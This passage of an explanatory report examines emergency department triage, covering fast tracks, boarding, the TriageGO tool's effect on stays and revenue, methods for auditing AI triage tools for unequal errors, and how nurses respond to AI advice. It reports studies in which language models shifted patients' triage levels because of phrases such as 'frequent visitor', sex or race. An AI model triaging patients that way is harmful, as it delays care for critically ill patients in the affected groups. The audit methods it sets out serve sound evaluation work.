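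A fast track avoids that conflict by giving patients who can be treated quickly their own queue. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, 2023) compares this design with two others. In a *fast track*, the nurse sends patients at levels 4 and 5 to a separate area, which some hospitals staff with nurse practitioners or physician assistants. With a *physician in triage*, a doctor or other qualified clinician joins the nurse, orders tests immediately and sends some patients home. *Vertical care* treats suitable patients in a chair, which keeps beds free for patients who need to lie down.

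Vertical care works only if staff choose the right patients. At the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, doctors used to choose them by judgment, and 72% of those they sent to the chairs later needed a bed. Feizi and colleagues trained a model on 49,350 visits to predict who would need a bed, then reduced its results to a short rule that required no software at the triage desk. Patients at levels 4 and 5 qualified for a chair, as did level-3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department was full, anyone in the waiting room qualified. In a before-and-after test reported in the journal version of *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, the rule cut the average stay by 11 minutes (4.2%) without harming the quality of care.

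Nurses can also start tests before a doctor sees the patient, following written protocols. *Advanced triage protocols in the emergency department*, a meta-analysis, pools seven randomized trials with 8,229 patients and reports a 36-minute reduction in length of stay. However, it gives the calculated effect as −0.36, which would be about 22 minutes if the unit is hours. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

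### How boarding limits the gain

*Boarding* means keeping admitted patients in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. These patients have already been through triage, so better triage does not free their beds. *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* (Berlyand, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers three emergency departments. In the largest, boarders typically took up 22% of the 75 beds, or about 17. Across all three, patients who arrived when the fewest beds were free were 91% more likely to leave without seeing a doctor than those who arrived when the most were free. More than two-thirds of the patients who left were at triage levels 1 to 3.

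Boarding also lengthens the stay of patients who go home. *Boarding is Associated with Reduced Emergency Department Efficiency* (Napoli, Ali and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 955 days at two US departments that had each put a physician in triage. Every extra 4 to 5 minutes of boarding was associated with one extra minute in the stay of discharged patients, and having a physician in triage did not weaken that association. At the community hospital, the physician shortened stays by 11.5 minutes after adjustment, but boarding grew by 29 minutes over the same period, enough to offset about half of that gain.

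Napoli (2026), in *Maintaining Emergency Department Operational Efficiency and Capacity Management*, reports that median boarding time in more than 1,000 US departments rose from 121 minutes in 2020 to 192 in 2022. If the link between boarding time and discharged patients' stays in the two departments holds elsewhere, those 71 extra minutes added 15 to 18 minutes to these stays, about as much as the 15.6 minutes TriageGO saved. Boarding times remained long in the winter months of 2024, when nearly 5% of patients admitted through emergency departments waited a full day for a bed, according to the University of Michigan's *Wait times for emergency hospitalization keep getting higher*. Alex Janke, who led the research, calls long boarding times the most important driver of crowding and long waits.

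Boarding is the main constraint in some emergency departments but not others. *A flexible simulation platform to quantify and manage emergency department crowding* (2014) found that shorter boarding times helped all patients at a simulated academic hospital that was short of beds. They made little difference to discharged patients in a department with nationally average figures, which admitted only 12.8% of patients and had beds to spare. A hospital should find out whether its patients are waiting for a bed, a doctor, a nurse or a test result before it pays for a tool to shorten the wait.

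AI might reduce boarding directly by predicting at triage who will need admission, so that staff can request a bed sooner. Mount Sinai plans to measure whether its admission model reduces boarding in live use, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Admitted patients at one Toronto hospital stayed in the emergency department for about 12 hours (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2013, *Implementing wait-time reductions under Ontario government benchmarks (Pay-for-Results)*). They typically waited about three hours after staff requested a bed, but the request itself came more than seven and a half hours after triage, so there was room to make it earlier. An earlier request helps if the delay lies in cleaning a room or arranging a transfer, but not if every ward bed is occupied.

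### TriageGO's effect on patient flow

In Taylor and colleagues' before-and-after study, the time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8 after TriageGO was introduced, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute drop to the tool, or about 5% of the original stay.

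Patients were already reaching a care area quickly, so most of the time saved must have come later in the visit. That fits the shift toward levels 4 and 5, because departments commonly send patients at those levels to a fast track or to chairs, as Levin and colleagues explain. A department without a fast track should expect a smaller gain. However, some of the time saved could also reflect a less sick group of patients, because the adjustment may not have removed all of that difference.

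### What the time saved is worth

Levin and colleagues estimated the financial effect of the TriageGO launch in 2026. They left out patients who went home before staff had decided on their care. Visits by the remaining patients rose 9.6%, from 81,464 before the launch to 89,259 after it, and hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million. The researchers measured revenue from billing records but had to estimate costs, which they did in two ways.

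The hospital-management method treats 70% of costs as fixed, because a department needs its building and core staff however many patients come. Another 20%, for supplies and drugs, rises with the number of visits, and the last 10%, for overtime and agency staff, rises with the hours of care. An extra visit brings in about $1,700 and uses about $320 of supplies and drugs, so most of the revenue becomes margin. The public-policy method assigns every visit the average cost of about $1,600, which leaves a margin of $98.

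| | Hospital-management method | Public-policy method |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in costs | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Rise in operating margin | $12.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Break-even price per visit if new patients fill the time saved | $66.02 | $4.69 |
| Break-even price per visit if the number of visits stays the same | $8.00 | None |

The break-even price is the most a hospital could pay for a tool without losing money, assuming stays become 5% shorter. A rough calculation comes close to the $66.02. Treating 5% more patients adds 4,073 visits, each bringing in about $1,378 after supplies and drugs, or $5.6 million in all. Dividing that by all 85,537 visits gives about $66 per visit. The $8.00 assumes that the hospital cuts overtime and agency labor by 5%, since shorter stays save no money if managers leave the rosters unchanged.

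The hospital-management method suits a short-term decision, when the department can treat a few more patients without new staff or rooms. It becomes less realistic over several years, because a department that keeps growing eventually has to hire and build. Neither method measures the benefit to the public. The hospital's extra revenue is a cost to insurers and patients, and the evaluation does not model what patients pay.

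About $2.2 million of the $12.6 million comes from a rise in average revenue per visit, from $1,698 to $1,722, rather than from a change in the number of visits. That rise could reflect prices or insurance coverage. Levin and colleagues describe a constant cost per visit, but in their figures costs rise in line with revenue. Holding the cost at about $1,600 a visit would give a gain of about $3.0 million instead of $0.9 million.

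### Did the tool bring the extra visits?

Levin and colleagues write that the efficiency gains created capacity for the 9.6% rise in visits. In their model, shortening stays by 5% makes room for about 5% more patients, just over half of the increase. Extra capacity also doesn't increase the number of people who need care. Feizi and colleagues note that US law requires emergency departments to serve everyone who comes, so shorter stays add visits mainly by keeping patients who would otherwise have given up and left.

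Before the launch, 1,940 of the evaluation's 83,404 patients (2.3%) left before staff had decided on their care, compared with 1,985 of 91,244 (2.2%) afterward. If the earlier rate had continued, about 140 more patients would have left. That is a small part of the 7,795 extra visits the evaluation counts. Sending fewer ambulances elsewhere could explain some of the rest, but Levin and colleagues give no figures for that.

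A more likely explanation is that demand rose across the country as the pandemic eased. CDC's *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* puts US emergency visits at about 140 million in 2021. The CDC estimate for 2022 was about 155 million, 11% higher. These are survey estimates and don't match the study periods exactly, but a 9.6% rise in three departments between 2021 and 2023 doesn't need a separate explanation.

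TriageGO may still have helped the departments cope. Stays usually get longer when arrivals increase, but these got shorter, and Levin and colleagues report that the departments added no staff or space. Some patients might have left without care if the departments had not used the tool. To estimate the financial value of keeping those patients, the researchers would need to estimate how many would have left, for example by using data from departments that had not yet started using TriageGO.

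A cautious buyer could count only the 140 or so patients who stayed. At $1,378 each, their visits are worth about $190,000, or roughly $2 per visit across the department. Adding the full $8.00 from lower overtime and agency costs brings the break-even price to about $10, far below $66.02. Levin and colleagues have published their spreadsheet, so a hospital can enter its own figures. The hospital should start with no extra visits and add only those it can trace to the tool.

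The researchers who did the evaluation have an interest in a high figure. Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics, whose parent company, Danaher, funded the work. Danaher also owns Radiometer, which now sells the tool. The researchers did not write an economic analysis plan beforehand, so they had not committed to a particular way of counting visits or costs. They acknowledge that their financial estimates would change if something other than the tool shortened stays or raised visits.

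### Alternatives without AI

The Toronto study directly tested the effect of adding staff instead of software. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 131 weekday shifts to usual triage or to triage with an additional physician and nurse, who examined patients and ordered tests while the patients waited for a bed. Patients at levels 2 and 3 who went home without seeing a specialist had a median stay of 4 hours 5 minutes on shifts with the extra team, compared with 4 hours 29 minutes on the others. The median wait for a doctor fell from 81 minutes to 55. Admitted patients gained little, perhaps because they were waiting for specialists and ward beds.

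Giving nurses a wider role in triage is a cheaper option. *Impact of employing primary healthcare professionals in emergency department triage* pooled eight randomized trials in which triage nurses did more than sort patients. Stays were 15.3 minutes shorter than with traditional triage, and the results varied little between trials.

More nurses throughout the department might also help. *Nurse Staffing and Emergency Department Crowding* (Muir, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) compared 410 US hospitals. Average stays were 8.5 minutes longer for each standard deviation increase in the share of emergency nurses who reported too few staff. That is a large increase, equivalent to roughly a third of a department's nurses changing their answer. The comparison can't show that hiring would shorten stays, and it relied on answers from an average of only four emergency nurses per hospital.

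| Change | Type of study | Difference in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| TriageGO | Before and after, three departments | 15.6 minutes shorter, all patients |
| Wider role for triage nurses | Eight randomized trials | 15.3 minutes shorter |
| Extra physician and nurse at triage (Cheng and colleagues) | Randomized by shift, one department | 24 minutes shorter for discharged patients at levels 2 and 3 who saw no specialist |
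| Physician in triage (Napoli and colleagues) | Before and after, two departments | 30 and 11.5 minutes shorter, discharged patients |
| Rule for choosing vertical-care patients | Before and after, one department | 11 minutes shorter |
| One standard deviation fewer nurses reporting short staffing (Muir and colleagues) | Comparison of 410 hospitals | 8.5 minutes shorter |

The studies measured different patients, so we can't use the table to rank the options precisely. But the evidence for a wider nursing role is stronger than the evidence for TriageGO, and the time saved is about the same. A hospital whose nurses can't yet order tests at triage could allow that before trying TriageGO. Where nurses can already order tests, TriageGO might not save another 15 minutes, because both may shorten the same part of the visit.

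Extra clinicians cost more than software, but they also treat patients. If a physician and a nurse together cost $280 an hour (an invented figure), the 6.5-hour shift in Toronto would cost $1,820, or about $38 for each of the 48 patients who typically arrived. A tool priced at $5 a visit would cost $240 over the same shift. The Toronto team sent 196 of its 750 patients home directly from triage. Three of those sent home came back within 48 hours, and none of the three needed admission.

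## Checking whether some patients are undertriaged more than others

Nurses already undertriage some groups of patients more than others, so a hospital needs to know whether an AI tool narrows or widens those gaps. In experiments, adding one phrase to a record, such as a mention of frequent visits, changed language models' triage decisions. There is little evidence from real departments. A hospital can use its own records to check for differences between groups, but it may have too few critically ill patients in a smaller group to get a clear answer.

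### Disparities in nurses' triage

In the Kaiser records that Sax and colleagues examined, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. They overtriaged 34.6% and 26.0%, respectively. Because both errors were more common for Black patients, moving all of them up a level would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage. After adjustment for age, vital signs, existing illnesses and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women.

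Some other groups had a lower risk of undertriage than one might expect. The adjusted risk was 19% lower for women than for men, 34% lower for patients aged 80 and over than for those under 30, and 5% lower for patients whose main language was not English. But these rates cover all visits, so a group with few critically ill patients can have a low rate even if nurses miss many of them. A low overall rate can also hide a problem with one condition. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, cite research in which women with an actual or threatened heart attack waited longer for evaluation than men.

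*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared patients with the same complaint across 249,829 visits to seven departments in the northeastern United States. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a higher number means less urgent. The gap of 0.13 between White and Hispanic patients is equivalent to placing 13 more of every 100 Hispanic patients one level less urgent. White patients were older, which could justify more urgent levels, but a gap of 0.10 remained among patients under 50.

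Doctors did more billable work for Black and Hispanic patients with chest pain than for White patients. This suggests that the Black and Hispanic patients were not less ill, though doctors may also order more tests when a language barrier limits what they can ask. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* also found racial differences in triage accuracy at another hospital.

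The two large studies had conflicting results on language. Joseph and colleagues found that patients who mainly spoke a language other than English received less urgent triage levels for chest pain, abdominal pain and nausea, whereas at Kaiser such patients had a slightly lower risk of undertriage. A hospital therefore has to measure its own nurses' triage before it tests a tool, rather than use a baseline from a published study.

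### How a tool acquires unequal errors

A tool trained on triage levels assigned by nurses learns any disparities in them. Training on outcomes avoids this problem only if equally ill patients receive the same care. *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes*, based on US data from 2005 to 2016, found that hospitals admitted Black patients less often than White patients, both to wards and to intensive care, although Black patients had a higher death rate. A tool trained to predict admission could therefore rate a Black patient as lower risk than an equally ill White patient.

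Patients with missing records can appear healthier than they are. TriageGO uses a patient's list of medical problems, which may be empty for someone who has always gone to another hospital. Nurses face the same difficulty. At Kaiser, people outside the health plan had a 15% higher risk of undertriage than members.

Information in the record can also be misleading. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* notes that labels such as "drug addict" and "poor historian" persist in records because staff copy them forward. One clinician's opinion may then appear several times in the text given to a language model.

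Nurses may record less about patients who need an interpreter. Joseph and colleagues explain that interpreting can take up much of the time available for triage, so nurses may shorten the interview or ask whoever is available to translate. Any tool that relies on the nurse's note then has less information to use. *AI Triage in Primary Care* also warns that tools calibrated mainly on younger or majority-language patients may give too little priority to people who describe their symptoms differently.

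Vital sign readings can be biased. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* notes that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin. If a patient's true saturation is 90% but the device shows 93%, the reading is above the ESI limit of 92%, so it gives neither the nurse nor the tool a sign that saturation is low.

Children pose a different problem because a heart rate of 120 is normal for a toddler but high for an adult. A tool trained on data from few children may not learn this difference. Ashour and El-Banna had only two pediatric studies to summarize.

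Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve these problems, because other details can stand in for it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that, in records from a Boston hospital, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency, which would favor White patients on average. TriageGO also uses the mode of arrival. Removing this input might reduce the racial gap but would also discard information about how ill people are.

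### What happens when one detail changes

In a *counterfactual test*, researchers run the same case through a tool twice, changing one detail. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published a large counterfactual test in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The researchers paired emergency patients from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston who seemed about equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later deteriorated. Three freely available language models picked the patient who deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records and checked whether the models changed their choice.

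*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons testing 18 kinds of patient detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These percentages are the worst results for any model and hospital, not averages. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

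Stigmatizing wording did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But part of this effect may come from medical facts rather than tone, because at least one comparison described patients in different medical situations. It set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today."

#### Neutral phrases change answers too

For *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added single phrases to 352 children's cases. They tested ten models and dropped one from the bias analysis because its answers varied too much between identical runs. The table shows how often the unadapted Qwen2.5-7B moved a child to a different triage level.

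| Phrase added to the case | Moved to a less urgent level | Moved to a more urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple recent emergency visits | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No emergency visits in six months | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |

The frequent-visitor phrase and its opposite have almost the same effect, so the model is mostly responding to the extra text. An auditor who tested only the first phrase would conclude instead that the model undertriages frequent visitors. The language phrases do differ in effect, and the difference favors children who need an interpreter. In Zhang's tests of 32 record details on 220 visits, some details also shifted GPT-4o-mini's triage level in the same direction whether the phrase was favorable or unfavorable. Auditors therefore need to compare each phrase with a matching one.

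The Qwen model that the same team had adapted to a hospital's records changed its answer in 5.3% of all tests, compared with 16.0% before adaptation. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, changed its answer in 40.8%. However, a consistent model is not necessarily fair. A tool that put every child at level 3 would never change its answer. The adapted model learned from the levels nurses assigned, and may also have learned the disparities in them.

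#### Sex and race

Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 pairs of cases that were identical except for the patient's sex and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, assigned different triage levels in 12.0% of pairs. Removing the name, sex and age should have made the two versions identical, but the model still assigned different levels in 11.9% of pairs. Most of the changes therefore look random, and their direction is more informative than their number.

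With the details included, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, a net disadvantage for women in about 4% of pairs. For chest pain, 91 changes went against women and 10 against men. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 showed no clear bias in either direction, and Nemotron-3-Super slightly favored women.

In *Disparity Laundering* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Yang gave 120 real cases to small teams of language models that discussed each patient before deciding. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that describing the patient as Black led to a more urgent decision in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. This is the opposite of the usual human disparity, but it would not correct nurses' undertriage of Black patients, because the models are responding to a word in the record and not to which patients are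 in danger.

These experiments are not fully independent. Zhang, Jarrett, Young and Wang all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the hospital's documentation habits could affect all four.

#### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing models to ignore patients' backgrounds or to be fair does not reliably fix the problem. Aljohani and colleagues told every model to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details, but these details still changed the answers. When Young and Matthews added a fairness instruction, DeepSeek's ratio fell only from 2.15 to 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano became less consistent, assigning different levels in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9%.

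Removing the patient's name, sex and age brought DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, but its agreement with nurses (kappa) fell from 0.54 to 0.45. Age matters in triage, so hiding it removes clinically useful information. A vendor that claims to have removed bias should show results for the exact model and instructions it sells.

### Can a tool narrow the gap?

The argument for AI triage is that a tool applies the same calculation to every patient, while nurses differ from one another and have to judge quickly. Joseph and colleagues suggest that decision support could make triage fairer, and they cite a system that reduced disparities at a hospital. They also warn that biased training data could reinforce the same disparities.

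The most direct evidence comes from Hinson and colleagues, who studied equity before and after the launch of TriageGO and present the tool as a way to make triage more equal. Like Taylor's study of the same launch, theirs had no comparison group, so any narrowing of a gap could have had another cause. Ashour and El-Banna describe the equity findings in their review as projections that depend on assumptions, not observed results.

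Triage can improve overall without narrowing the gap between patient groups. Across the TriageGO departments, the share of critical patients marked urgent rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. Suppose one group made up 90% of those patients and its share rose from 79% to 84.2%. The share in the remaining 10% could have fallen from 77% to 73.2% and the totals would still match the published figures. A hospital should ask how many critical patients there were in each group, and how many of them were not marked urgent, before and after the launch.

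### How to run the audit

The audit compares the tool with nurses working alone on the same patients, ideally during a silent trial.

1. **Choose the groups before looking at the results.** Age, sex, race and language are the obvious ones, but the experiments also point to psychiatric history, frequent visits and patients new to the hospital. Some combinations deserve their own check, as the Kaiser result for Black men shows. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined sex and race together for this reason. The list should be short, because ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap when none exists.
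2. **Count the missed patients among those who had a serious outcome.** This is undertriage with the right denominator. Intensive care alone is a poor outcome measure if doctors admit one group less readily, so the count should include deaths, including those soon after patients go home.
3. **Check calibration in each group.** The sum of the predictions for a group should be close to its number of critical patients. For a tool that gives only a level, the auditor can compare how often patients at each level had the outcome.
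4. **Change one detail at a time.** Each phrase needs a matching neutral or opposite phrase, and some cases should go through twice unchanged to measure random variation.

An audit should count patients with missing demographic data separately. Joseph and colleagues note that staff often record demographic details after triage and sometimes never complete them. If the most urgent patients have no language or race recorded, the audit will leave out the patients who are most important to include.

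### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

A tool can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still miss far more critical patients in one of them. In this invented example, the tool gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 1% and marks those at 20% as urgent. In both groups, exactly 20% of the patients given the higher risk are critical, as are exactly 1% of those given the lower risk.

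| | Aged 80 and over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted risk of 20% (urgent) | 500 | 100 |
| Predicted risk of 1% (not urgent) | 500 | 900 |
| Critical patients | 105 | 29 |
| Critical patients missed | 5 (5%) | 9 (31%) |
| False alarms among non-critical patients | 400 of 895 (45%) | 80 of 971 (8%) |

To miss only 5% of the younger critical patients, the department would have to mark about 760 more young people as urgent at a risk of 1%, while older patients with the same risk waited.

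The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be the share of a group that is critical, and v the share of its urgent patients who turn out to be critical. Then

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v].

If two groups have the same v and the same sensitivity but different values of p, their false-alarm rates must differ. Young and Matthews credit Chouldechova with proving that these standards of fairness cannot all be met when the outcome is more common in one group, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

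Human triage showed the same tension in Nguyen's Boston study. Nurses did not miss a larger share of critical patients among the oldest, but level 3 was poorly calibrated for that group. DeepSeek's levels were similarly calibrated for women and men, with admission rates differing by at most 1.3 percentage points at each level, but the model favored men when only the name and sex changed. That shift affected 4% of pairs, which may be too few to show up in admission rates.

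A hospital therefore has to decide which measure to put first. For safety, it should be the share of critical patients the tool misses, because waiting can harm them. If that share is higher in one group, calibration helps to explain why. If the tool understates that group's risk, the developer can correct the predictions. If the tool is well calibrated for the group, its critical patients look less ill in the data the tool receives, and the hospital needs better information, such as from a professional interpreter or a repeat set of vital signs. Using a different threshold for each group would also close the gap, but it raises questions under anti-discrimination law.

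### When the result is inconclusive

Suppose that in a silent trial the tool misses 80 of 500 critical patients in one group (16%) and 15 of 60 in another (25%). The gap is 9 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 500 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 points. The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 5.8, or from about −2 to +20 points. The tool may treat the groups equally, or it may miss more than twice as large a share of the smaller group. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading, because the audit has not ruled out a serious disparity.

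More data from the larger group would hardly help, since the 60 critical patients in the smaller group account for 92% of the uncertainty (measured as variance). The audit needs about 200 critical patients in the smaller group, and a proportional increase in the larger one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. If 60 took a year to accumulate, 200 would take more than three years. The hospital can reach that number sooner by running the tool on past records or by pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version.

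In the meantime, clinicians should read the charts of all 15 missed patients and a similar number from the larger group. Fifteen charts are too few to establish the size of the gap, but clinicians may find a cause in them. If six of the 15 patients needed an interpreter and had a one-line note, the hospital can improve its interviews with such patients without waiting for more data. The hospital can also continue the one-detail tests, because they don't require new critical patients.

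The nurses' results for the same 60 patients matter just as much. If nurses working alone missed 20 of them, rejecting the tool because of the gap could leave the smaller group worse off. If they missed only eight, the tool should not lower the triage level a nurse has given any patient in that group until the hospital has found out why the tool missed more.

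## Deciding what the tool may do and what the nurse decides

One way to divide the triage decision is to let the tool make the nurse's chosen level more urgent but never less urgent. Hospitals need a rule like this because wrong advice can mislead even skilled people. In one experiment, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when the suggested answer was wrong. Professional bodies accept AI as support for triage staff but not as a replacement. That position doesn't settle when the nurse should see the tool's answer or what should happen when it differs from the nurse's. For most departments, the safest start is to have the nurse choose first and let the tool recommend only a more urgent level. But the best evidence from live use comes from TriageGO, which recommends a level before the nurse chooses one.

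### Five roles for the tool

The earlier example of 100 critical patients shows how much the tool's role matters. Nurses working alone recognize 80 of them. The tool flags 12 of the 20 they miss, but fails to flag seven of the 80 they recognize.

| Role | Main gain | Error it invites | Critical patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag possible undertriage only | A second chance to catch a miss | Taking the absence of a flag as reassurance | 80 to 92 |
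| Give a second opinion after the nurse has chosen | Can correct overtriage too | Giving up a correct level | 73 to 92 |
| Recommend a level first | Speed and consistency | Accepting the level without checking | 73 to 92 |
| Recheck patients in the waiting room | Finds patients who get worse | Alerts that nobody answers | Depends on who gets worse |
| Assign levels without a nurse | Saves the most staff time | Misses that nobody corrects | 85 |

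At the top of each range, nurses accept every good correction and no bad ones. At the bottom, they do the reverse.

If nurses stay as careful as before, a tool that only flags undertriage can't cause the seven patients whom only the nurses recognized to be missed. It suits risks that are recorded in the chart but not obvious at the triage desk. Basu (2026) notes in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that Kaiser nurses undertriaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often, and patients on high-risk medications 30% more often. But flags can't reduce overtriage, and every false alarm that a nurse accepts adds to it. The argument for this role rests mostly on arithmetic, since no randomized trial has tested it.

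Inspira Health uses KATE as a second opinion. Before introducing the tool, Inspira found undertriage in 23.2% of all visits and 51.1% of high-risk presentations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*. The 23.2% figure is seven times the Kaiser rate, so the two organizations probably defined undertriage differently.

A second opinion from an AI can improve physicians' decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians answered questions about a patient with a possible heart problem, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. When first asked what to do next, only 12% chose the right course, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 26% would have had the patient come back in a week, and nobody chose too urgent an answer. Many of the improvements after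 the advice were on this question.

When the tool recommends a triage level first, the nurse has an answer within seconds. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. Nurses valued the quick suggestions and having the same standard whoever was on duty. Of the roles a tool could have, this one has the strongest evidence from live use, which comes from TriageGO but lacks a comparison group. However, any wrong recommendation reaches nurses before they have made up their own minds.

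Patients can get worse after their first assessment, so the tool should recheck them while they wait. It gets new data only if somebody repeats the vital signs or the patient wears a sensor. Monitoring can still perform poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in hundreds of US hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

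The case for assigning levels without a nurse rests on tests in which software outperforms nurses. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o chose the same level as the physician for 76.1% of patients, compared with 53.1% for nurses. But Grok 3 matched the physician for only 47.0%, so a good result for one product is weak evidence of how another will perform. At Mount Sinai, the admission model identified 70.8% of the patients who needed a bed, and nurses identified 64.8%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025).

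Tests of AI triage tools usually start from information that staff have already collected. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a November 2026 review, found 13 reports that met its definition of agentic AI, only two of which evaluated live work with nurses. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not establish autonomous nursing practice. On present evidence, hospitals should not remove the nurse from triage.

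### Automation bias and routine dismissal

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The opposite is *routine dismissal*, in which staff reject advice out of habit, even when it would have helped a patient. A department can have both problems at once. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations, but a surgical resident expected to be afraid of contradicting the system in real time, even without knowing how accurate it was.

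In the experiment closest to triage, advice had little influence. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate from charts how likely each of 59 critically ill patients was to survive. The physicians then saw a computed probability and could revise their estimates. They typically moved only 4 percentage points closer to the advice, and they rated their trust in it at 4 out of 10.

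Nursing students were far more easily swayed. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 of them and 12 licensed nurses on remote patient monitoring, which resembles a waiting-room recheck. Each participant saw ten cases and rated their concern, from 0 to 10, that the patient would need emergency care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, which presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger.

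Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stay constant, feedback raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 26% of the time, because

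4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) ≈ 0.26.

Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so their break-even point is about 42%. Most products should easily exceed both figures. Even when there is an average gain, the tool can seriously harm the patients it gets wrong, and in triage those may be the patients for whom waiting is most dangerous.

The radiologists in the opening example took part in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. The software first made ten correct suggestions to win the readers' confidence, then was wrong on 12 of the next 40 mammograms. Inexperienced readers did worst, with 79.7% of their answers correct when the software was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Real products are wrong less often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the experiment can't predict the size of the effect in a hospital. It does show that experience only partly protects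 readers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

People also follow bad advice from colleagues. Physicians in *Do as AI say* often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Asking a second nurse to review a disputed case will therefore work better if that nurse assesses the patient before hearing the tool's answer or the first nurse's.

The absence of a warning can mislead too, and this is the main danger of a flag-only tool. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If nurses come to expect a flag for every sick patient, the number of critical patients they recognize alone could fall from 80 to 75. Half of the tool's 12 corrections would then bring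 the total to 81, only one more than without the tool.

#### Why nurses learn to ignore alerts

Routinely dismissing a tool's flags can be reasonable when the events it flags are rare. In the earlier example, a department has 10,000 visits and 200 critical patients. Nurses mark 160 of those patients as urgent and leave 40 at levels 3 to 5, along with 7,644 patients who are not critical. If a flag-only tool catches 24 of the 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the 7,644, it raises 406 flags, of which about 6% are correct.

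If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the flags are worth answering even though 94% of them are false alarms, because a 6% risk is well above the 3.2% threshold for that ratio. Nurses need to know this before the launch, or they will reasonably conclude that the tool is broken. With 200 visits a day, the department would see about eight flags a day and one correct flag every two days.

### Whether explanations help or merely persuade

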